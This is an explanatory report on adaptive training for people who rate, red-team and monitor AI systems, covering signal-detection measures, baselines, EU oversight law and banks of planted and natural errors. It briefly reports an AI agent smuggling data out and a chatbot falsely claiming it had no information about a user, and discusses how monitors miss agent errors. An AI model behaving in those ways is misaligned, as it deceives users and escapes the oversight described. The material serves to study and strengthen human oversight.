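# Adaptive training to help the people who rate and oversee AI catch its errors

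## What raters, red-teamers and monitors do, and how adaptive training works

Adaptive training is instruction that changes with the learner's answers. A vocabulary app, for example, might keep bringing back the words a student gets wrong. The same approach might help the people who check artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the companies that build them and the organisations that use them. Raters judge whether answers are right, red-teamers look for ways to make a system fail, and monitors watch systems at work and step in when needed. These people miss many errors, especially subtle ones, and two people with equally good scores may miss different ones. Adaptive training would identify which errors each person misses and focus practice on those.

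The broader term for this work is human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they add that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role usually goes to subject experts or people specially trained to detect AI failures.

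### Three jobs

An overseer may be a rater, a red-teamer or a monitor, and one person can hold more than one of these jobs.

A rater judges model outputs, either to produce training data or to measure how good a model is. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. These raters read answers from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and highlighted passages they thought were culturally or linguistically wrong. For each passage, they recorded the type of error, explained it and rated its severity.

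A red-teamer searches for inputs or situations that make a model fail. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, bans image generators that foreseeably and reproducibly produce child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards. Its preamble allows legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies. A red-teamer doing this check looks for requests that get past the system's refusals.

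A monitor watches a stream of AI outputs or actions and flags the bad ones. One example is a software developer overseeing a coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands by itself and occasionally pauses to ask permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how developers tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve as the requests keep coming. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its automated tests.

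Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so a rater who prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one pushes the model towards fluent wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that monitors could have a similar effect. If a developer counts their hurried approvals as successes, training may come to favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve quickly. Their position paper presents this as a possible feedback loop and does not measure how often it occurs.

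Researchers also use ratings in evaluations. The verdicts in *JuICE* serve as an answer key for scoring AI judges, so a judge would be penalized for finding an error that the key lacked. To guard against this, *JuICE* had models propose further passages as possible errors, which the human raters then confirmed or rejected.

A red-teamer's findings influence whether a company releases a system or repairs it first. A monitor's judgements can stop a system that is already running, either in a single case or more widely. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital AI tool that reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who spots a wrong reading overrides it for that patient. If wrong readings accumulate, a committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead may suspend it for the conditions affected.

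### Recognising an error and searching for one

Confirming an error that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it unprompted. The dataset *Counsel* (2026) contains mostly the easier kind of work. Language models acting as judges went through the records of AI agents step by step and flagged apparent errors. Human raters then decided whether each flagged error was real and whether the judge's criticism was sound. The raters saw only records in which a judge had flagged something, because reading the rest would have meant redoing the original evaluation, which the makers considered more cumbersome. That was sensible, but it meant that no rater could catch an error in a record that the judges had left unflagged.

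The *JuICE* raters had to search for errors, but only within one answer at a time. Red-teamers search much more widely, because they have to find inputs that make the AI fail. No one knows how many failures there are to find, so no one can say what share a red-teamer caught. Monitors fall somewhere in between, because they are given the actions to review but have to pick out the suspicious ones themselves.

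The difference matters for training because a rater may agree at once that a citation is fake when a colleague points it out, yet never think to look it up alone. Practice on errors that are already highlighted would do little to build the habit of checking. Gaube and colleagues separate three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. They list training as a way to help with noticing and interpreting, but it cannot supply information that the interface hides.

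### Hits, false alarms and error types

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, the psychology of telling a faint signal from background noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well job candidates work with AI assistants, takes the same approach to tasks in which candidates check AI output.

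The basic measures require only counting. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers, 20 of which contain an error.

| | Flawed answers flagged | Flawed answers passed | Sound answers flagged | Sound answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 |
| Rater B | 18 | 2 | 48 | 32 |

The *hit rate* is the share of flawed outputs that a person flags, which is 70% for Rater A and 90% for Rater B. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that a person wrongly flags, which is 10% for A and 60% for B. A high hit rate can come from flagging too much. B flags 66 answers to find 18 errors, and a person who flagged every answer would have a perfect hit rate. Overall accuracy can be high even when a person flags too little, since someone who passed all 100 answers would be right 80 times and catch no errors. Psychologists therefore separate *sensitivity*, how well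 someone tells flawed outputs from sound ones, from the *criterion*, how much evidence that person needs before flagging. Rater A has better sensitivity, and B's higher hit rate comes mainly from a lower criterion.

The totals also don't show which errors got through. An *error type* is a group of model errors that share a cause or a telltale feature, such as invented citations. If all six of A's misses were invented citations, A needs practice with citations and would gain little from another general course. If A then also got better at spotting faulty arithmetic, that would be *transfer*, meaning improvement on errors or tasks that the training didn't cover.

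### The adaptive loop

For Rater A, an adaptive program would run roughly as follows.

1. The program shows an output from an *error bank*, a collection of flawed and sound outputs with verified labels. The program has the verdict on file and the rater does not know it.
2. The rater answers "flawed" or "sound", and perhaps marks where the flaw lies and how confident they are. The program records all of this.
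3. The program revises its estimate of what this person can catch, with a separate estimate for each error type. A missed citation lowers the figure for citations and need not touch the one for arithmetic. Education researchers call this kind of running estimate *knowledge tracing*.
4. It chooses the next item in the light of the new estimate. Rater A now sees more citations, and some of them have to be genuine. With nothing but fakes, A would simply learn to flag every citation.
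5. The rater receives feedback: the correct verdict and, ideally, the detail that gave the error away, such as a journal volume that does not exist.
6. Some time later the rater judges new outputs without any help. A rising score during practice may only mean that A remembers the items.

The program repeats the first five steps many times before it reaches the last. Some designs would hold the feedback back or group it.

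An *adaptive test* also chooses each item based on the answers so far, but it does so to measure a person rather than teach them. Peh and colleagues explain that such a test chooses the item that gives the most information at the current estimate of ability, so it spends little time on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. The question that best measures a person's ability may not be the one that teaches them the most. Peh and colleagues also warn that an item no longer measures what it did once it circulates among candidates, which is another reason to keep the material for the final step separate from the practice items.

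Fixed training gives everyone the same written guidelines, slides and qualifying test. It can still be long and expensive. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project in which people write and correct detailed descriptions of videos. New annotators typically need one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on exams with unseen material, and this training is the project's largest single expense. The project does respond to individuals to some extent, since managers may stop annotators with consistently low accuracy and ask them to correct their own work or do extra introductory tasks. But managers can't tell from a low score alone what an annotator needs help with.

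Parts of the training loop could also run during live work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the monitor catches them, and responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for other purposes.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that the benefits of training overseers seem inconsistent across studies. One reason may be that much AI training teaches facts. Peh and colleagues point out that a person can know that models make things up and still miss a fabrication in their own work under time pressure. Tests of "AI literacy" have the same weakness. Of the 16 scales found by a systematic review that Peh and colleagues cite, only three measured performance. No published trial appears to have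 run the full adaptive loop with AI raters, so the case for it has to draw on studies of AI oversight, of other jobs in which people look for subtle faults, and of education.

### What European law asks of overseers

In the European Union, training overseers is also a legal matter. The 2024 AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI inside products such as lifts or toys and, according to the European Commission, certain systems in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration and border control.

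Article 14 concerns how the provider, usually the developer, designs such a system. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it;
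- interpret the output correctly;
- decide to disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article sets a hit rate or prescribes a form of training. Both mainly cover systems in use, so they are far more relevant to monitors than to people who rate answers for a training set.

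The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these two articles without changing their wording. The duties for the listed high-risk areas, originally due on 2 August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit certain requirements for AI in products, including Article 14, where the law for that product already gives equivalent protection.

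Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to providers and deployers of AI systems, whether high-risk or not, since February 2025. It originally required them to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. The adopted text weakened this duty. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The stated reason for the change was the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

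A company could satisfy an inspector with a slide course and an attendance list. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that outsiders can observe whether someone received training, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person can overrule a machine in practice. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a stake in the argument, but the paper's medical example supports it. In a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, the researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias.

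Training succeeds if people catch more errors after it than before, without raising more false alarms. The question is whether training that adapts to each person's misses can achieve this, and what resources it would take. The answer has to cover errors outside the error bank, because people may learn to spot only the failures they were shown, while the models they oversee keep producing new ones.

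## Measuring how well people catch errors before training

To find out whether training has worked, an organisation has to know how well its overseers did without it. A baseline is a test they take before training, without feedback, on AI outputs for which the testers already know the correct verdicts. The test conditions should match the job, so overseers who normally have a search engine, or a second AI that comments on the first, should have the same tools in the test. They should also judge some items unaided, because AI help can change a score without changing the person's skill.

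### Verdicts and the mix of items

A baseline is only as accurate as the answer key used to score it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 tasks of the kind overseers do, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. But if one label in ten is wrong, a flawless rater scores only 90%, and some of that rater's correct catches count as false alarms. In one case, raters were marked wrong for calling an AI agent's behaviour suspicious, but when the researchers read the record, they found that the agent had smuggled data out. The label seems to have recorded whether the agent's hidden task succeeded rather than whether its behaviour was suspicious.

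The test also needs sound outputs, or it can't measure false alarms. A rater who passes everything can still have high overall accuracy, so *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives right and wrong answers equal weight in its scoring, and that rater gets 50%, the same as guessing. For a test of fixed length, roughly equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs are a sensible choice. However, errors at work are usually much rarer, which can change how well people look for them.

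### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every output leaves a person with some degree of suspicion. Flawed outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The person flags anything above their criterion. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, two formulas recover the person's sensitivity and criterion from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

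d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and someone who can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is positive for someone reluctant to flag outputs, negative for someone who flags them readily, and 0 for someone with no leaning either way.

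In the earlier example, Rater A has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38, while Rater B, who flags far more, has a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77.

The same arithmetic can show that a course only seems to work. Suppose a rater's hit rate rises from 60% to 75% while their false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 36%.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 36% |
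| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| Accuracy if half the outputs are flawed | 70% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy if a tenth of the outputs are flawed | 78% | 65% |

The rater flags more of everything and is no better than before at telling errors from correct answers, yet counting only the errors caught would show a gain of 15 points. An employer may still want this change if a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary check. But asking people to flag more might achieve the same thing without a training course.

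The drop from 1.09 to 1.03 means nothing by itself. With 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, the standard error of d′ for this rater would be about 0.19, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.06. (A perfect score causes a different problem, because z(100%) is infinite. Testers commonly get round it by adding half a case to each of the four counts.)

Estimates for single error types are even less certain. If a rater catches six of ten invented citations, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Calculating d′ for citations also requires genuine citations that the rater might wrongly flag, so the test has to record which part of an output the rater objected to. A baseline test long enough to estimate every error type precisely for every person would take many hours.

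### When an AI offers its own verdict

Many overseers now work with an AI assistant that also checks the output. Their baseline also needs to be split by whether the assistant was right or wrong. This differs from the split between flawed and sound outputs, because an assistant can approve a flawed output or reject a sound one.

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on their 3,957 items, some with AI help and some without. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Unaided groups were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but the groups and Sonnet often failed on different items. Only the unaided groups were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. In one set of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet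 accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

The 62.5% figure comes from a vote of three people, and individuals usually do worse. On questions about cultural knowledge, unaided groups reached 71% while individual raters averaged 60%. Training targets individuals, so its baseline has to come from individual scores.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each and no indication of its confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. In the second, the model Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong.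 Judged by overall accuracy alone, the first kind of help would look useless and the second mildly useful, but with both, people corrected the AI much less often, and those corrections are a large part of the reason for having a person there.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They recruited for each condition in a separate study and can't confirm from their records that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also describe two mistakes in their baseline that they corrected before publishing. In one dataset, leftover data from an earlier round gave the unaided groups about seven answers per question, against about three for the aided ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, and this alone reversed the apparent effect of the help. In another dataset, the answer-reading software silently discarded a quarter of the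 unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared forms of help with tighter controls, using separate groups from one pool of raters over the same period. The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker did better than the average rater, scoring 87.7% against 75.1%, so the researchers focused on the 280 sentences it was least confident about.

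Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters where it was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. Showing only its search results and selected quotations worked better. Where the fact-checker was right, accuracy was 79.3%, against 71.3% unaided. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% unaided, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Of the nine kinds of help, this was the only one that improved accuracy when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

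An overseer may lean towards the AI before seeing any argument because it has a good record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants scored about 55% by themselves and 71% after discussing the questions with the model. They would have scored 75% if they had adopted its original answers.

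Any baseline where people see an AI's answer should include that comparison. A person who scores 71% may look competent, and much better than before, yet do no better than the AI alone.

In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions, researching each online for about 20 minutes. They scored 73% to 74%, and the model was again right on 75%. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in the part of the study that paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not that claim settled the question.

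These studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. In the first study, some participants caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself, and the researchers doubt that this would work on a more consistent model. Participants were right in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, but in 20 of those the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat and argued for it. A baseline should therefore show everyone the same fixed output, or it may credit people with catching errors that the model corrected.

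Confidence is a poor guide to which judgements to trust. Shi and colleagues measured human confidence by how far the three raters agreed with each other. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Agreement among raters scored 0.64, so two or three people agreeing is only weak evidence that they are right. The models' stated confidence scored 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. A baseline should also record each person's stated confidence, since calibration scores need it.

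Baselines also go out of date. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again in a later round, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, which they attributed to practice. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. By then the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate than those working unaided. A company that ran a course between those two rounds could easily have credited the course with the whole 7.6-point gain. Avoiding this mistake requires a comparison group that takes both tests and does the same work in between but skips the course.

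### Why people miss errors

A baseline shows which errors a person misses, but whether training can help depends on why they miss them. People miss some errors because they don't know the subject. Recchia's participants were close to guessing when they worked alone because few people know evidence law or Lojban. They could not have discovered that a translation used the wrong verb just by reading it closely. Training can fill such gaps if the subject is narrow enough to teach. Otherwise, it is quicker to find an overseer who already knows the subject.

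Other misses come from a lapse of attention, when everything the person needs is on the screen. Shi and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is male. When then asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it honest, although one of the suggestions pointed out the problem. The example isn't typical, because the researchers picked it for the unusually large effect of the help, but it does show people missing an error that others with no special knowledge had spotted in under a minute. Such misses seem to be the best candidates for practice.

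People also have no way to check some errors. Zhu and colleagues study *error verifiability*, which is how well a model's explanation lets a reader tell whether its answer is right. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right or wrong and by whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. Their score is raters' accuracy with the explanation, averaged across the four groups. A good explanation has to expose errors that were hard to see without it, and must not lead readers to change judgements that were already correct.

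Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a maths test judged answers to competition-style problems without scratch paper or a calculator. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With so few students the difference may be chance, but the explanations gave them no great advantage.

For their larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used AI raters, whose verdicts had agreed moderately with the students'. Rewording the explanations, for example as numbered steps or in simpler language, didn't reliably help. Pointing out where an explanation diverged from the model's other attempts at the same problem helped in maths, but not for factual questions, where only notes from an outside fact-check helped consistently. Even the most attentive reader won't catch a false date in an internally consistent paragraph without looking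 it up, so a rater who has no search tool needs one before any training.

Having the tool isn't enough either. Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes to research each question and still became surer of wrong answers. Checking well is a skill that includes looking for evidence that the AI is wrong, and people seem to differ widely in it. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing the model's answers. The ten averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to explain this spread, but it suggests that the same course won't suit everyone.

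None of these studies sorted individual misses by cause, but a baseline test could add a short second round to do this. Testers would show the person each missed output again with the relevant passage highlighted. If the person now sees the error, the problem was probably attention. If not, the testers supply the relevant fact, and if the person then sees the error, they lacked knowledge. If checking the passage requires searching for a source or running the code, the testers provide the tools and watch whether the person uses them well. The round would also need to highlight some correct passages, because otherwise the highlighting would reveal that a passage contains an error.

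### What rater error does to a model's score

When organisations use human ratings to measure how good a model is, the raters' mistakes end up in the model's score. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out the size of the distortion. In the terms used here, their formula is:

share of answers rated correct = (1 − false-alarm rate) × true accuracy + (1 − hit rate) × (1 − true accuracy)

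A rater with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a model is right on 80% of questions, it appears 72% accurate to this rater. A model that is right on 50% appears 60% accurate. The rater underrates the better model and overrates the weaker one, which shrinks the 30-point gap in their accuracy to 12 points.

If the hit rate and false-alarm rate are known, one can turn the formula round:

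true accuracy = (share rated correct − (1 − hit rate)) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the better model, this gives (0.72 − 0.40) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.80, which is correct. But dividing by 0.40 also magnifies any random error two and a half times. With 400 rated answers, the standard error grows from about 2 percentage points to nearly 6.

A rater's error rates have to be estimated from a baseline, which adds uncertainty. With a baseline of 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs, the standard error would be about 13 points, and even unlimited further ratings would only reduce it to about 12. Choi and colleagues derive the limit mathematically and don't test the correction on real raters. This limit implies that a company with noisy raters may gain more from a longer baseline than from more ratings.

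The correction also assumes that raters make errors at the same rate on the new outputs as they did in the baseline. This may not hold when the model changes. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model through its training, using wrong answers to school maths problems that AI raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. After reading the model's explanation, the raters caught about 72% of these errors at an early stage of training. They caught 60% after the developers tuned the model on preferences between answers, perhaps because the wrong explanations had become more fluent. If a new model's errors were harder to spot in this way, and the human rater's hit rate fell from 60% to 40% without anyone noticing, the correction would give an accuracy of 90% for a model that is right 80% of the time.

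If nobody has measured the raters' error rates, one rating per answer generally can't reveal the model's true accuracy. Choi and colleagues recommend repeating the ratings or having experts settle disputed cases. They add that the same problem affects AI judges. A company that checks an AI judge against unreliable human labels learns how often the judge agrees with those humans, which may be quite different from how often it is right.

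Training also changes raters' error rates, so it can shift a model's score even when the model stays the same. After the course described earlier, the same rater, now with a 75% hit rate and a 36% false-alarm rate, would score the model that is right 80% of the time at only 56%, down from 72%. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that the model had got much worse. An organisation that trains its raters therefore has to measure their hit and false-alarm rates again before comparing new scores with old ones.

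## Building a bank of known errors to train on

The error bank supplies the outputs for the baseline, practice and later tests. Each entry holds the task, the output, a verdict, the location and nature of any flaw, its error type, and a note of where it came from.

The outputs should come from the models and tasks the overseers work with. A random sample shows which errors are common, but it contains few errors if the model is usually right, so builders also have to look where errors are likely.

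### Establishing the verdict and marking the flaw

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long, expert-checked solutions to hard problems in subjects from medicine to coding. In the medical dataset, two clinicians answered each exam question and assessed GPT-4's answer to it. They could use the internet but couldn't see the official answers, and they spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Those questions may have been especially hard, the official answers may have been wrong, or the mostly UK-based clinicians may have followed different practice from the American exam. The researchers couldn't tell which, so they marked all 97 as unreliable and left them out of their results.

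For arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts reviewed each sentence. A sentence counted as flawed only if two of them objected, and as correct only if none did. In surgery this left 479 of 2,383 sentences in dispute, about a fifth, and the researchers excluded those from testing. A training program should also exclude disputed sentences, because there is no reliable way to mark a trainee's answer right or wrong when experts disagree. But these sentences probably include some of the subtlest errors, so without them the errors in the bank will be easier to catch than the ones raters meet in their work.

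A rater can give the correct verdict without finding the error. On the legal arguments, one expert's verdicts agreed with the reference for 89.5% of sentences, but an AI model that compared the explanations judged that the expert's matched the reference for only 58.7% of the flawed sentences. Each flawed entry therefore needs the error's location and an explanation of what is wrong. For step-by-step solutions, Recchia and colleagues numbered the steps and recorded the first wrong one. Later steps are often wrong only because they build on it.

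Omissions are harder to mark, since the output contains nothing to highlight. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators marked omissions on the original text and unwarranted additions on the translation. They also graded each error's severity and said at the end whether they had marked all the important ones. Annotators could mark an omission in a chatbot's answer in a similar way, by highlighting the part of the user's request that the answer neglects.

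The visible symptom may also be far from its cause. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) gives the example of a dashboard that shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an exchange rate failed to update several steps earlier. Its answer key lists the faulty component and the components that link it to the symptom. An AI agent that names the right cause after inspecting less than half of that path gets no credit for a supported diagnosis. Across the seven models tested, an average of 18% of correct diagnoses failed this check. A bank for human monitors could apply the same rule by recording which files they open.

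Sorting flaws into types takes some judgement. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) labels errors in answers to scholarly questions and groups the labels into seven categories, all of which came up again in the unprompted comments of ten experts. It drops "misleading" as a label because many different errors can make an answer misleading. That label would also be a poor error type for training, since a rater couldn't tell from it what to check. The categories overlap, and an answer with two flaws gets both labels.

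### Natural, planted and generated errors

*Natural errors* are errors a model made during ordinary work. They resemble the errors overseers will face, but someone has to find and verify each one, so the bank contains only errors that people were able to find.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out faults in other models' answers. One test set consisted of faulty code that raters had already caught during ChatGPT's training. The researchers found these bugs natural but comparatively easy to spot. They also ran CriticGPT on training answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without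 critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Comparing the two figures doesn't cleanly measure the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Still, someone building an error bank can't assume that an output is sound because one rater approved it.

People building an error bank can confirm errors more reliably when there is a program to run. Kwok and colleagues searched public code repositories for bug fixes and kept those where the bug appeared before the fix and disappeared after it. This method doesn't need a rater to confirm the bug, but it still finds only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

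*Planted errors* come with a verdict, a location and an explanation, because the person who inserts the error can write them down. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to catch than natural ones, and more severe on average.

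The mix of errors was different too. One version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. People who practised only on planted errors might develop similar gaps, and might also learn to recognise the editor's style. To check for obvious giveaways, the researchers trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models did poorly. Anyone building a bank of errors can run the same check. If a simple program can sort flawed from sound outputs by their length or punctuation, people may learn to do so too. Making harmless edits to the sound outputs would help to hide the difference.

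A model can generate errors easily, but people still need to check them. Recchia and colleagues asked GPT-4 to corrupt expert solutions to university-level problems and report what it had changed. Of 187 questions with solutions, 95 passed manual review. In four of those 95, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer. For a set of science questions, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts.

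McAleese and colleagues had suggested training models to plant errors, and researchers have since tried several ways of making such errors more natural. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that the bugs a coding agent introduces on request lack variety and are typically far simpler than real ones. It instead asks the agent to add a feature and keeps the result if it breaks an existing test. These accidental bugs were harder for other models to fix. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes new exercises from the code an agent leaves behind when it tries to fix a bug and fails.

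Selecting only hard errors can also skew the bank's mix of error types. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that models inserted into scientific papers, a filter that removed easy errors took out nearly all the implementation errors GPT-5 had inserted. Builders should count the items in each error type after every filter, or a type may vanish without anyone noticing.

Practice on planted errors may not teach people to catch natural ones, even when the two match closely. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, studied the mistakes that small models made in multiplication and wrote a program to imitate them. For Google's Gemma 3, the program could reproduce 99% of a sample of the natural mistakes exactly. After training on the imitations, Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Wu and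 colleagues think this is because a model's own mistakes depend on the work around them. People may generalise better than a model with a billion parameters, but that needs testing. A bank can use planted errors for much of its practice, provided it keeps enough natural ones to test whether the practice worked.

### Finding patterns in a model's errors

A large collection may contain thousands of flawed outputs, too many for people to sort by hand. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to draft a list of common error patterns from records of agents' reasoning. The researchers then read some of the records and refined the list. They designed it to cover correct answers too, because an agent can reach the right conclusion by faulty reasoning.

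Not every pattern is worth teaching. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures:

coverage = flawed outputs that fit the pattern ÷ all flawed outputs

error ratio = flawed outputs that fit the pattern ÷ sound outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are flawed.

| Pattern | Flawed | Sound | Coverage | Error ratio |
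|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is longer than 300 words | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Answer cites a court case | 40 | 50 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Question concerns maritime insurance | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.00 |

Most of the errors are in long answers, but three in four long answers are sound, so length is a weak sign of error. Answers about maritime insurance are usually wrong but very rare. The court cases are the best choice for training. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for the error ratio, so at least one in three matching outputs is wrong. They add that the right cutoff depends on the stakes, and that doctors might want to be warned at a much lower ratio.

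A rater must be able to see the pattern before knowing whether the answer is flawed. "Cites an invented court case" wouldn't work, because every such answer is flawed and calculating the error ratio would require dividing by zero. Raters use the pattern to decide when to check and the error type to know what to look for.

There may also be less to teach about better models. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the cutoff, covering 37.6% of its errors. They found only one such skill for GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors.

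Both measures count all of a model's errors, including those that everybody catches. An older method, IntegrAI, also takes people's decisions into account. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed it to find situations in which people should rely on an AI more or less than they do.

1. Researchers record how people answer alone and when they choose to rely on the AI.
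2. A program turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar examples lie close together.
3. The program searches for a region where relying on the AI, or ignoring it, would most improve on people's present habits. A centre, a radius and a weight for each dimension define the region. It must be neither too small nor too large, and a minimum share of its examples must call for the same decision.
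4. The program adds further regions one at a time, counting only the improvement over those it already has.

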